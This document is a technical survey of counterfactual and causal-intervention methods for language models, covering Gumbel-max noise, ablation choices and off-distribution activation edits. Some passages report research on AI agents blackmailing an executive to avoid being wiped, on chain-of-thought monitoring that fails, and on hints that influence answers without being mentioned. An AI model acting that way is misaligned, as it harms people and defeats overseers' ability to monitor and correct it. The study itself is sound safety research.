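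They used this to ask what a text would have been like if someone had edited the model first. One editing method, MEMIT, changes a small part of the weights to alter a single fact. They used it to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL and, in a separate edit, to move koalas from Australia to New Zealand. The original model continued 500 five-word Wikipedia openings, almost none of which should relate to either fact. After the MEMIT edits, the replayed continuations differed from the originals by an edit distance of 10–15%. The other methods, including steering and instruction tuning, caused larger changes.

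Of the counterfactuals for 75 sentences that originally placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% kept it in Paris. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a pope.

These side effects are real in that the edits must have altered the probabilities on unrelated text, but the percentages depend partly on the sampler. In the three-token example, every way of relating the draws changes the token at least 30% of the time. Gumbel-max changes it 37% of the time, cumulative sampling in the order 1, 2, 3 changes it 60%, and unrelated draws change it 71%. The 45.4% figure for Paris also depends partly on how the noise was chosen. Noise inferred from a text that contains "Paris" favours "Paris", so the edited model would probably produce it less often with fresh noise.

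McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, apply the same inference to essays written by students rather than sampled from a model, in order to show students a better version of their own work. They compute noise that would have made a language model write the essay, then rerun the model with the same noise and a prompt for a higher-scoring essay. If the model assigned a low probability to one of the student's words, the inferred noise for that word has to be large, so the noise carries a lot of information about the text.

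On one of two datasets, the revised essays matched the intended scores much better than those from three other methods (an agreement of 0.67, against 0.33 for the next best), although one of the other methods stayed closer to the original essays. On the other dataset, the revised essays did best on both measures. The noise is a useful tool here, but no one would say that it caused the student's sentences. Multiplying the noise by a constant keeps more of the original essay, and the model then no longer samples from its own probabilities.

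### Chance without noise variables

Beckers argues that the standard way to find out what a language model would have said to another prompt should be much simpler: we run the model on that prompt and ignore the original output. Whether this is right depends on what we take a language model to be, and Beckers distinguishes three readings.

On the literal reading, the model includes its actual sampler, with the random number generator and the seed. Everything is then deterministic, so every counterfactual has a definite answer if the seed is known. But that answer can depend on irrelevant details. If the seed comes from the clock, for example, the output the model would have given for another prompt can depend on whether it ran on Tuesday or Wednesday.

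On the idealised reading, the draw is pure chance with the stated probabilities, regardless of how the software imitates chance. Beckers considers this the intended meaning of a language model and compares it to the usual interpretation of programs that use random numbers, which also leaves out how the computer generates them.

The Gumbel reading includes the sampler in the causal model, as the literal reading does, but it also assumes that the language model stays the same when we swap one sampler for another.

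The distinction between the Gumbel and literal readings is less sharp in practice. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, implements Gumbel-max. The Gumbel equation therefore describes how a program using that sampler picks tokens. If the researcher has recorded the random number generator's states, a replay shows what that program would have output with the same random numbers at the same positions. Beckers could fairly reply that this holds only for that particular program, and no longer holds if someone installs a different sampler.

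The idealised reading needs a causal model without noise variables. Beckers had developed such models in *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024), where an equation can allow several values for the same parent values. In the probabilistic version, each variable has a probability distribution given its parents. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Beckers agrees with the statistician Philip Dawid that we shouldn't assume universal determinism or invent unrealistic variables, but also agrees with Pearl that a general theory of counterfactuals is possible.

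In these models, we learn from what happened only how each variable turned out given its parents' actual values. In a counterfactual, a variable therefore keeps its actual value if all its parents keep theirs. If any parent has a different value, the variable is sampled again from its probability distribution given the parents' new values.

Suppose a prompt influences a token T1, and T1 alone influences a second token T2. The actual outcome was T1 = a and T2 = c. Under a different prompt, chance decides T1 again. If T1 is again a, T2's only parent has its actual value, so T2 is certainly c. The counterfactual here therefore differs from a fresh run, in which T2 would be c only with its usual probability.

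A language model differs because each new token depends directly on the entire prompt as well as on all earlier output. Changing the prompt therefore gives every output token at least one parent with a non-actual value, and chance decides all of them again. Beckers proves that, for any other prompt x*,

P(output would have been y* | prompt x, output y, prompt x* instead) = P(y* | x*).

By the same rule, if someone changes a token in the middle of an answer, the earlier tokens stay the same and the model generates the later ones again. The method requires no access to the sampler, so it works for commercial models when only their output is available.

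*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) objects that Beckers's counterfactuals lose the predictive power of causal statements, and that they would make it look like good policy to decide a country's diplomatic relations by coin toss. The objection hardly affects language models, because there the counterfactual for a new prompt is exactly the prediction for a new run.

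A more serious difficulty is that the rule depends on whether a parent's value differs, even when the difference doesn't matter. In one of Beckers's examples, 1,000 outputs are equally likely on either prompt, and the actual output is number 1. By Beckers's rule, the chance that the output would still have been number 1 on the other prompt is only 1 in 1,000, although changing the prompt does not change the probabilities.

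We could give each word of the prompt its own variable and draw arrows only where there is some influence. If the changed word had no influence, the output would then certainly have stayed the same. But if the word altered the probabilities by even a billionth, the output would again be left entirely to chance. Gumbel-max has no such jump, because a tiny change in the probabilities creates only a tiny chance of a different token. Beckers's rule avoids an arbitrary choice of noise, but its answer depends on whether an arrow is in the graph, however weak the influence it represents.

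### When stability helps and when it gets in the way

Beckers treats stability as a bias that someone may add for a purpose. It helps someone who wants to revise a text while keeping most of it, or to show the effect of a small edit without distracting, unrelated changes.

Gumbel-max sampling favours the answer that the model actually gave. This gets in the way of counterfactual explanation, which looks for a small change to the input that would have led to a very different output. Suppose a model approved a loan when the probability of approval was 0.6, and a lower income would have reduced that probability to 0.5. If the two decisions are sampled independently, the lower income would have led to a refusal half the time, but only 17% of the time with Gumbel-max. Someone searching for changes that lead to refusal would therefore find fewer of them.

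Beckers adds stability without choosing a noise model by excluding the outputs that would violate it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In the three-token example, this excludes token 1 and leaves token 2 with 37.5% and token 3 with 62.5%. Beckers objects that Gumbel-max adds assumptions beyond stability. In another example, the drawn token has zero probability on the other prompt, and the remaining two have probabilities of 40% and 60%. Gumbel-max changes these to 35% and 65%, though nothing about the observed draw seems to justify the change.

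But excluding and rescaling causes a worse problem. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) requires that counterfactual probabilities, averaged over everything the model might actually have said, equal the ordinary probabilities for the other prompt. Beckers's stable version fails this test in the example with A and B. After a draw of A, which has probability 0.6, stability excludes nothing, so A keeps its probability of 0.5 on the other prompt. After a draw of B, stability excludes A. A's average counterfactual probability is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, but its ordinary probability on the other prompt is 0.5. Gumbel-max passes the test (0.6 × 0.833 = 0.5), and so does Beckers's original rule. The stable version may still be useful for selecting interesting outputs, but it can't be an account of what the model would have said.

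### Counterfactuals about meaning

All of these methods work on tokens, and the same token can mean different things in different contexts. Pona and colleagues imagine a text adventure in which a language model picks a numbered option. It meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. Now suppose we want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. A method that favours the observed token raises the probability of "2", which makes it more likely to predict that the model would face the lion, even though the model hid from the bear.

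Their solution is to add a variable for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious. The method has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the observed meaning, not behind the token.
2. Use that noise to work out the meaning of the action in the new situation.
3. Choose an action with that meaning, weighted by how likely the model is to take it.

They tested this on short biographies by GPT2-XL, after steering the model from male towards female subjects. The most probable profession differed from the original in 40% of cases with the token method and 4% with theirs. Since they had told their method to carry the profession over, this mainly confirms that it works as designed. Repeated counterfactuals for the same biography were also more alike with their method than with the token method about 80% of the time, which is more independent evidence.

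Whether keeping the profession the same is an improvement depends on the question. Ravfogel and colleagues want to estimate what the edit would have done to the text. If steering towards female subjects really makes the model write about different jobs, they would count that as a side effect and want to measure it. A method that holds the profession steady would miss this change, because it estimates what the edited model would have written about someone in the same profession.

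Moving to meanings doesn't remove the original problem either. If the probability of a cautious action is 0.6 in the first situation and 0.5 in the second, the chance that an agent that was cautious in the first would also have been cautious in the second could be anywhere from 0.167 to 0.833. The user also has to choose the meaning variable. An agent that hid from the bear was both cautious and passive, but with the lion the cautious option and the passive option might differ.

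### What holds for every noise model

An answer is a fact about the model, rather than a stipulation, if it is the same under every noise model that fits the probabilities. The range from 0.167 to 0.833 passes this test, but choosing a single number within it requires a further assumption. Average effects also pass. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records for 114 people, then changed each person's sex and reran the model with the same noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Rerunning the model with new noise would give the same average change in income, apart from sampling error, but the share of people whose income changed depends on the noise model.

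Shared noise is useful even to someone who thinks Gumbel-max is a fiction. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compare language models by giving them the same noise on the same questions, which they call coupled generation. Two identical models would then give identical answers, whereas with separate noise one might look better by luck.

Suppose one model answers a question correctly with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5. The expected difference in their scores is 0.1 regardless of how their random draws are related. The variance of the difference is 0.49 with separate noise and 0.09 with shared Gumbel noise, so sharing the noise gives the same precision with less than a fifth as many samples. In experiments with real models, sharing noise reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. The benefit was largest for nearly identical models and almost disappeared for very different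 ones.

Win rates are another matter, because they depend on how answers are paired. With separate noise, the better model in this example gives the only correct answer 30% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. With shared noise, the figures are 10% and 0%. The gap is the same, but with three or more models even the ranking can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct three models that answer two questions with these probabilities of success:

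| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average accuracy | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| Model 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| Model 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model 1 ranks last with separate noise and first with shared noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that an advantage under the usual method may not be genuine. The shared-noise result agrees with average accuracy in this case, but the separate-noise figures are equally true of the models. They describe what happens when a person asks two chatbots the same question and compares the replies, since the two services draw their tokens independently.

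## Tokens that feed back into the model

A single forward pass has no loops, but each sampled token becomes part of the input to the next pass. A causal model with one variable for the text and one for the output would therefore have arrows in both directions between them.

The usual solution is unrolling, which gives each variable a separate copy for every time step, so that the loop becomes a chain. Simmons (2025) models text generation this way in *Heads or Tails*. The prompt tokens and one random number per step are exogenous. An equation computes each generated token from all the earlier tokens and that step's random number. Arrows between tokens run only from earlier to later ones, so the graph is acyclic.

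### What collapsing time would cost

The two-neuron network shows what happens without unrolling. Let its second input be the current token T, which is 0 or 1, and let its output Y become the next token. Y is the absolute difference between the inputs, so the first input selects the rule:

- If the first input is 1, next token = 1 − current token.
- If the first input is 0, next token = current token.

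With the first input at 1 and a starting token of 0, the network produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If we drop the time steps, the rule becomes T = 1 − T, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies, so the collapsed model has no solution even though the network still runs. With the first input at 0, the rule becomes T = T, which both values satisfy. The real network would repeat its starting token forever, but the collapsed equation no longer contains that token.

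Collapsing a process's steps into one equation does less harm when the process settles down. Suppose each step replaces a number with the average of that number and 4. The process approaches 4 from any starting point, and the collapsed equation X = (X + 4)/2 has the single solution 4. But X = 2X − 4 has the same solution, and repeatedly doubling a number and subtracting 4 moves it away from 4. Starting from 5, it gives 6, 8, then 12. A collapsed equation gives the values at which a process could settle, but doesn't show whether the process reaches them.

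Some causal models allow cycles. Geiger and colleagues define a model's solutions as all the settings that satisfy every equation, and accept that there may be none. They cite Bongers and colleagues (2021) for causal interpretations of cyclic models. Their example is bubble sort, which goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The unrolled model has a separate variable for every position on every pass. Geiger and colleagues merge each position's variables into one that holds its whole history. These histories constrain each other, so arrows run in both directions. They then keep only the value each history settles on, and the resulting model maps unsorted lists to sorted ones.

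A causal abstraction can therefore contain a loop even if the program it describes has none. This works well for sorting, where we often care only about the final list. It works less well for text generation, which rarely reaches a stable state. Researchers also usually want to change one particular step, such as the third pass, and let the later steps follow from it, but no setting of the merged variables represents that change.

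Unrolling creates a problem because text has no fixed maximum length, while the usual definition of a structural causal model assumes finitely many variables. Simmons's basic version assumes that the lengths of the prompt and the output are known. Ravfogel and colleagues allow infinitely many variables as long as the order of dependence is well-founded, meaning that no chain of causes goes back forever. For each setting of the exogenous variables, the equations then have exactly one solution, which we find by computing the variables in order.

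Equations whose graph has no loops can still have more than one solution if the sequence has no first token. One example is a sequence of 0s and 1s that extends back forever and follows the rule "next = 1 − current". Two different sequences satisfy every equation, because any given position could hold either a 0 or a 1. If the sequence has a first token, the value of that token determines all the others.

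### One set of weights at every position

Unrolling gives each step its own equation. An edit during a single pass changes only that step's equation. But all the equations contain the same weights, so retraining the network or editing its weights changes every equation.

In the alternating example, H1 produces every 1 after the starting token. Setting H1 to 0 once gives a different result from holding it at 0 throughout.

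| Edit | First six tokens |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| H1 set to 0 in the third pass only | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| H1 set to 0 in every pass | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The single edit delays the alternation by one step, while the permanent edit stops it. No change to the weights could reproduce the single edit, because the same token, 0, leads to 1 after the first pass and to 0 after the third.

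Ravfogel and colleagues include the weights among the variables of their model. A permanent edit is then an intervention on the weights, which have arrows to every position, and a one-time edit is an intervention at one position. The distinction matters because steering and weight editing often act throughout a text, so their effect on the tenth sentence combines their action on that sentence with the consequences of altering the nine before it. Researchers who report the effect of setting a neuron on generated text therefore need to specify the positions at which they set it.

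### Texts of different lengths

A changed token can also make the rest of the text longer or shorter. Suppose a model works out a sum in five sentences, but takes seven after an edit. The sixth sentence might then state the result in the original text but be part of the calculation in the edited one. Ravfogel and colleagues let the end-of-text symbol repeat forever, so that every numbered position has a value in both texts. This allows a comparison at every position, but the comparison may not be informative, because the same position can hold different steps of the calculation.

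Researchers therefore often compare what the texts contain instead of what stands at a given position. The final answer is the easiest variable to compare this way. For the steps before it, *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) matches sentences by meaning. It measures how much more often a later sentence appears when an earlier one is present than when a different sentence replaces it. The later sentence counts as present if its closest match in the new text has a similarity score above 0.8, the median in the paper's data. A stricter threshold could count the same pair of texts as different, so the size of the measured effect depends partly on this choice.

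### Words and stored states

Besides the written tokens, a transformer passes vectors called keys and values from one step to the next. The activations at each position produce these vectors, and later positions read them through attention. Programs store the vectors to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In an unedited run, the text determines all of them, so a causal model with only tokens as variables can predict the next token's probabilities, but it can no longer do so once someone edits an activation.

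Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked the language model Qwen3-4B for a whole number from 1 to 30. It answered 17, with 15 fairly close behind. They then changed the activation of one neuron just before the answer, and removed the edit before the model processed the answer's first digit. That digit was 1 with or without the edit, but the second digit changed from 7 to 5. Since the written text was identical up to that point, the edit must have changed the second digit through the stored states.

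Copying all the affected keys and values from one run into the other made the second run give exactly the first run's answer. Copying only those in layers 32 and 33 carried over about 68% of the effect on the preference between 7 and 5. This was enough to turn the edited run's 15 back into 17, but not to turn the unedited run's 17 into 15, because the edited run was much closer to a tie. Huang and Liu chose this prompt because it produced the only change of answer in 199 measured conditions. On another prompt, the edit shifted the probabilities but the answer stayed at 17. The example shows that the route exists, but not that it often decides an answer.

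Stored states can also hold information that the words at their positions do not express. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes models that solve problems with a row of meaningless dots before the answer. For 500 pairs of addition problems, the researchers copied the stored states at 100 dots from the first problem into the second. The dots themselves stayed the same, but the first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking. With systems of equations, most of these changes spoiled the second problem's answer without fully replacing it with the first's.

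If a researcher rewrites a reasoning step and runs the network on the new text, both the words of that step and the states computed from them change. Information from the prompt and the earlier text, including anything the network has already computed in its states for that text, can still reach the answer without passing through the rewritten step. If the researcher keeps the later sentences instead of regenerating them, those sentences can also carry information from the original step, because the model generated them from text that included it.

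Other experiments hold the reasoning fixed and change the prompt. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid disease from patient records. Including the patient's sex made the correct diagnosis more likely in some cases, but the written reasoning almost never used it. The researchers took reasoning that the model had written without the patient's sex in the prompt, kept its words and stored states fixed, and added the patient's sex to the prompt. They then had the model answer at the point where it had settled on a diagnosis.

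The direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex, and about 14% for a line about queries on thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. Most of the influence therefore seems to pass through the reasoning, even though the reasoning doesn't mention it. Bürger and colleagues held words and states fixed together, so their result doesn't show which of the two carries the influence.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested the effect of the written reasoning alone. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the opening sentences of each under the same question without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The model had to compute new states from the hint-free prompt, so only the transplanted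 sentences could carry the hint's influence. The more sentences they transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

This is good evidence that the words can lead the model to the hinted answer, but weaker evidence about the hint's effect, because all 40 selected pieces of reasoning ended in that answer. Reasoning that reached the same answer by chance, without a hint, would also have made it more likely as more sentences were included. Comparing the two would show how much the hint added. The word "Wait", which often introduces a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, and this finding depends less on the selection.

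In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) block routes inside the network by preventing the answer from attending to either the prompt or the reasoning. Blocking attention to the prompt does not isolate the effect of the reasoning's words, because the network computed its internal states for the reasoning while attending to the prompt. Those states can carry information that the words omit.

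On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a DeepSeek model only 54.3%. Yet removing the reasoning shifted Qwen's answers less than the DeepSeek model's. Jia and colleagues had expected the opposite and conclude that the test is an unreliable measure of faithfulness. But it may have correctly measured how much the answers depend on the reasoning, since a model can depend heavily on its reasoning and still not mention a hint.

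### Does a written step cause the answer?

Reasoning models write out many steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. To find out which steps matter, Bogdan and colleagues studied ten difficult mathematics questions that a DeepSeek model answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each question. The solutions had 144 sentences on average.

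In one test, they stopped the model before and after each sentence, made it answer immediately, repeated this 100 times and compared the answers. Calculations had the largest effects. In another test, resampling, the model continued 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. Of the continuations from before the sentence, they kept only those that began with a sentence of different meaning. In this test, plans and expressions of uncertainty, including changes of mind, had the largest effects.

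One example is a question about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's initial reasoning pointed to 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. Sentence 13 of the reasoning introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing an immediate answer at that point did not show the rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

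A plan has little effect on the answer if the model must answer immediately, but a large effect if the model has time to carry it out. A calculation can instead change the immediate answer but have little effect when the model has more time, because the model may redo the calculation if someone removes it. Testing the immediate answer and testing the answer after further reasoning give different results because they measure different counterfactuals, and the results would still differ with unlimited samples.

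A third test by Bogdan and colleagues keeps the later words unchanged but stops them from attending to the sentence. It is meant to measure the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also includes effects through everything in between. The two sets of results correlated at only 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) uses a similar approach, hiding parts of the reasoning and measuring how far the probability of the answer falls. Among 13,737 passages, chains of calculation were over-represented 11-fold in the critical ones. This fits the results for forced answers, since the model again cannot redo the hidden work.

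Resampling has a weakness too, because a removed idea may return a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the idea no longer returns, and call the number of rounds its resilience. They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI agent learns from company emails that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail.

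Statements about survival were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four rounds. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For comparison, moving a probability from 50% to 53% is a change of about 0.002. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. In the simpler test, which allows removed ideas to return, all types of sentence looked roughly equally important.

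Macar and colleagues regard this as evidence that stated self-preservation does not drive the blackmail, though they allow that the text may not match what happens inside the network. Replacing one sentence is an intervention, but the refined test then keeps only the continuations that later avoid a topic, which adds a selection effect. A continuation that never mentions a plan to blackmail may have taken a different course for some other reason, and the test would count the whole difference as an effect of the missing plan.

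### Steps the model would not have written

Earlier researchers often wrote the replacement text themselves. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues (2023) inserted a mistake into a model's reasoning and had the model regenerate the rest. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences that the model itself might have written at that point. To insert doubts or ethical concerns into reasoning about blackmail, for example, they used sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in other contexts. For comparison, they sampled many continuations from the model at the chosen point and kept those that expressed the intended meaning.

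Sentences from outside the context mostly had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. The immediate reactions to the two types differed less, and in mathematics the pattern partly reversed.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
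| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In mathematics, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does.

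If a person and the model produce the same words at the same point, the network computes the same states and the same probabilities for what follows, so the difference must come from which words each method inserts. "Express doubt here" is an ambiguous manipulation, like "set total cholesterol to medium", because many sentences express doubt and they have different effects.

In one example, the model has just written that only the executive can start the wipe. After the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this", it continues writing about the executive's keycard. In another, the model has raised the possibility that someone else has the passcode. After the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative", it turns to writing to the board. The resampled sentence fits the idea before it, which gives the model a specific idea to reconsider. But in a different continuation of the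 same text, the model did not change course after that sentence either, so single examples are weak evidence.

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models had only very modest success at detecting such edits, and were about as good at detecting changes to other models' reasoning as to their own. Open suspicion of tampering is therefore probably not the main reason models disregard inserted text, though a network can react to an odd sentence without being able to report that it is odd.

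Which replacement to use depends on what the researcher wants to know. To find out what a step contributed to the model's own reasoning, a researcher would naturally compare it with steps the model might have taken instead. Someone who plans to insert a fixed warning into a deployed model's reasoning needs to test that exact warning, however unlikely the model would be to write it. If an expression of doubt written by the researcher has almost no effect, that is a correct result about that sentence, but it would be a mistake to read it as a result about doubt in general.

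### When the environment answers back

The blackmail experiment ends with the model's response, so nobody has to work out how the executive would have replied. A deployed agent sends an email or runs a program, reads the result and acts again. Unrolling this loop still gives an acyclic graph in which the model and its environment take turns, but researchers have equations only for the model's turns.

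Suppose the first input to the two-neuron network now comes from an environment. In the record, this input was always 1 while the tokens alternated. One environment that fits the record always sends 1. Another sends 1 until a token repeats, and 0 from then on. Their outputs differ only after an edit, such as setting H1 to 0 in the third pass.

| Environment | First six tokens after the edit |
| --- | --- |
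| Always sends 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Switches to 0 after a repeat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Knowing everything about the network isn't enough to determine which row is correct. A researcher who reruns the network with the recorded inputs will get the first row in either case, because the inputs are held fixed as if the environment would not have reacted to the change. The result is still exactly what the network would have done with those inputs.

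For a real agent, the researcher could instead repeat the whole episode with live people or websites. The environment can then react, but the researcher can't restore the state of mind in which a colleague read the original email, so this method gives average effects, as a medical trial does. If a second language model plays the colleague, the researcher again has equations for the whole loop and can rerun it exactly. The counterfactual then describes an agent writing to that language model, and the researcher would have to test how well it applies to a human colleague.

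## Setting activations to values that no input produces

Setting activations can put a model in a situation it would never have reached by itself, as can a sentence that a researcher writes into its reasoning. The equations of the two-neuron network return outputs for any values of H1 and H2, but no input makes both neurons positive. The edits below all start from the input (3, 1), and some take values from the input (1, 4).

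| Edit | H1 | H2 | Y | Z | Does any input give this state? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| H2 copied from (1, 4) | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 | No |
| Both neurons set to their average over the two runs | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | No |
| H1 set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, any two equal inputs |

In an ordinary run, Z is always Y or −Y, so the outputs 5 and −1 cannot occur together. The edit that produced them used only values that the neurons take in ordinary runs, so restricting edits to such values does not guarantee a state the network can reach. Avoiding zero is not a reliable rule either, because it would exclude the only one of the three edits that leaves the network in a reachable state.

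Setting an activation to 0 works here because a ReLU neuron is often at 0 anyway. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) regards setting activations to 0 as generally unprincipled, except for units whose default value is 0. The third neuron of the larger network, which computes x1 + x2, does not have a default value of 0. On the input (3, 1) its activation is 4, and setting it to 0 leaves the state (2, 0, 0). No pair of positive inputs produces this state, because their sum cannot be 0.

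Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping activations one at a time always gives a reachable state only if every combination of the values the activations can take is itself reachable. H1 and H2 fail this condition. If each input is larger half the time, a quarter of random single-neuron swaps make both neurons positive. S and D also fail it, because S is always the absolute value of D.

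The network that compares two pairs meets the condition if we treat H1 and H2 as one variable and H3 and H4 as another. Copying the first variable from a source gives the state that the network would have on an input made of the source's first pair and the base's second pair. When inputs can vary the variables independently, every swap gives a state that some input produces, which is a reason to group neurons this way.

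### What to put in place of a value

Researchers often measure how much a part of a network matters by ablation, which means replacing its value and measuring the damage. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two sources of damage: the replacement deletes information about the input, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Setting H1 to 0 on the input (3, 1) deletes the fact that the first input is larger by 2, and the rest of the network receives the values it would receive if the inputs were equal. Setting H2 to 3 while H1 is 2 gives the rest of the network contradictory information.

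The common replacements answer different questions:

| Replacement | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Zero | What if this part added nothing to later sums? |
| Mean | What if this part had its average value over some reference inputs? |
| Resampled | What happens on average if this part responds to another input, drawn at random? |
| From a paired input | What if this part responded to an input that differs in one chosen respect? |
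| Optimal constant | How well could the network do without this part's information about the input? |

Replacing an activation with its mean over a set of reference inputs, or with its value on one of them, removes only the information that varies across those inputs, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If every reference input is a sentence about two people in a shop, the replacement keeps the information that the sentence is about two people. This is useful for isolating a narrow task, but a part that only recognises the type of sentence will look unimportant.

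*The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours resampling as probably the most principled choice, because every replacement value occurs naturally. But a value that occurs naturally in one part of the network can be impossible in combination with the rest, as in the state (2, 3). The same paper points out that mean replacement uses the average activation, while resampling averages the effects. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(H1 − 1), and H1 is 2 or 0 with equal probability. Replacing H1 with its mean of 1 gives 0, but the average over resampled values is 0.5.

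Replacing activations with zero tends to do the most damage. The parts of a transformer share one residual stream, so zeroing a part that is irrelevant to the task can give later, relevant parts abnormal inputs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this explanation and reports that a circuit needs more components to perform well with zero replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero replacement for its main experiments but repeats them with mean values, since zero is an arbitrary value for the model.

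Li and Janson propose replacing the part's value with the constant a that minimises

average of L(M_a(X), M(X)),

where M(X) is the normal output, M_a(X) is the output with the part held at a, and L measures how far apart they are. Any extra damage from another replacement that ignores the input must then be spoofing, because the constant removes just as much information. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences about Mary and John. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. By this reckoning, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the zero and not from the missing information.

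The constant that causes the least error can still put the network in a state that no input produces. Suppose the only inputs are (3, 1) and (1, 4). The average squared error in Y is 2 if we replace H1 with zero or a resampled value, and 1 if we replace it with its mean, which is also the best constant here. But holding H1 at 1 gives the impossible state (1, 3) on the second input, while holding it at zero always gives a reachable state. Li and Janson's method works well for measuring how much a part's information matters, but less well for studying what the network normally does, because the search accepts any constant that keeps the output close to normal.

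### When leaving the normal range matters

Grant and colleagues checked three common edits in language models: adding the difference between two groups' average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximation, and swapping rotated coordinates found by a version of distributed alignment search. They measured the earth mover's distance between edited and natural activations, which is roughly how far the points in one set have to move to match the other. For all three edits, this distance was larger than the distance between two samples of natural activations. They also mention that other researchers have multiplied feature values by up to 15.

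Such departures are harmless to a claim if they don't change the calculation the claim is about. Grant and colleagues stress that an edit can be harmless only relative to a claim. For example, moving the two-neuron network from (2, 0) to (1, 1) puts it in an unreachable state, but S is still 2, so Y is too. This edit is harmless to the claim that Y depends on S, but not to a claim about Z or about how much each neuron contributes to Y.

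An edit can also produce the expected answer by a route the network never normally uses. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, four numbers feed three ReLU neurons, and the network answers "A" if the neurons' sum is above 0. The third neuron outputs 0 for all four of the example's states, two of which are A states and two B states. Adding the average difference between A and B to the B states changes both answers to "A", but for one of these states the whole change comes from the third neuron. A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that the edit had activated the mechanism that normally produces "A".

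When Grant and colleagues moved the edited states to the nearest point among averages of real A states, the answers no longer changed. They take this to confirm that the original effect came from leaving the normal range. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the nearest point is midway between the two A states, and the network doesn't answer "A" there either. The correction also removed the effect for the other B state, where the change had come through a neuron that one of the A states uses. An average of real states may not be a real state itself, as with (1, 1.5).

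Some effects of an edit appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a context value and a third answer, "C". The edited state still leads to "A" when the context value is below 0.75, but to "C" above that. Without the edit, "C" requires a context value of at least 1. An edit that looks safe in one set of prompts can therefore change behaviour in another, and nobody can test every context.

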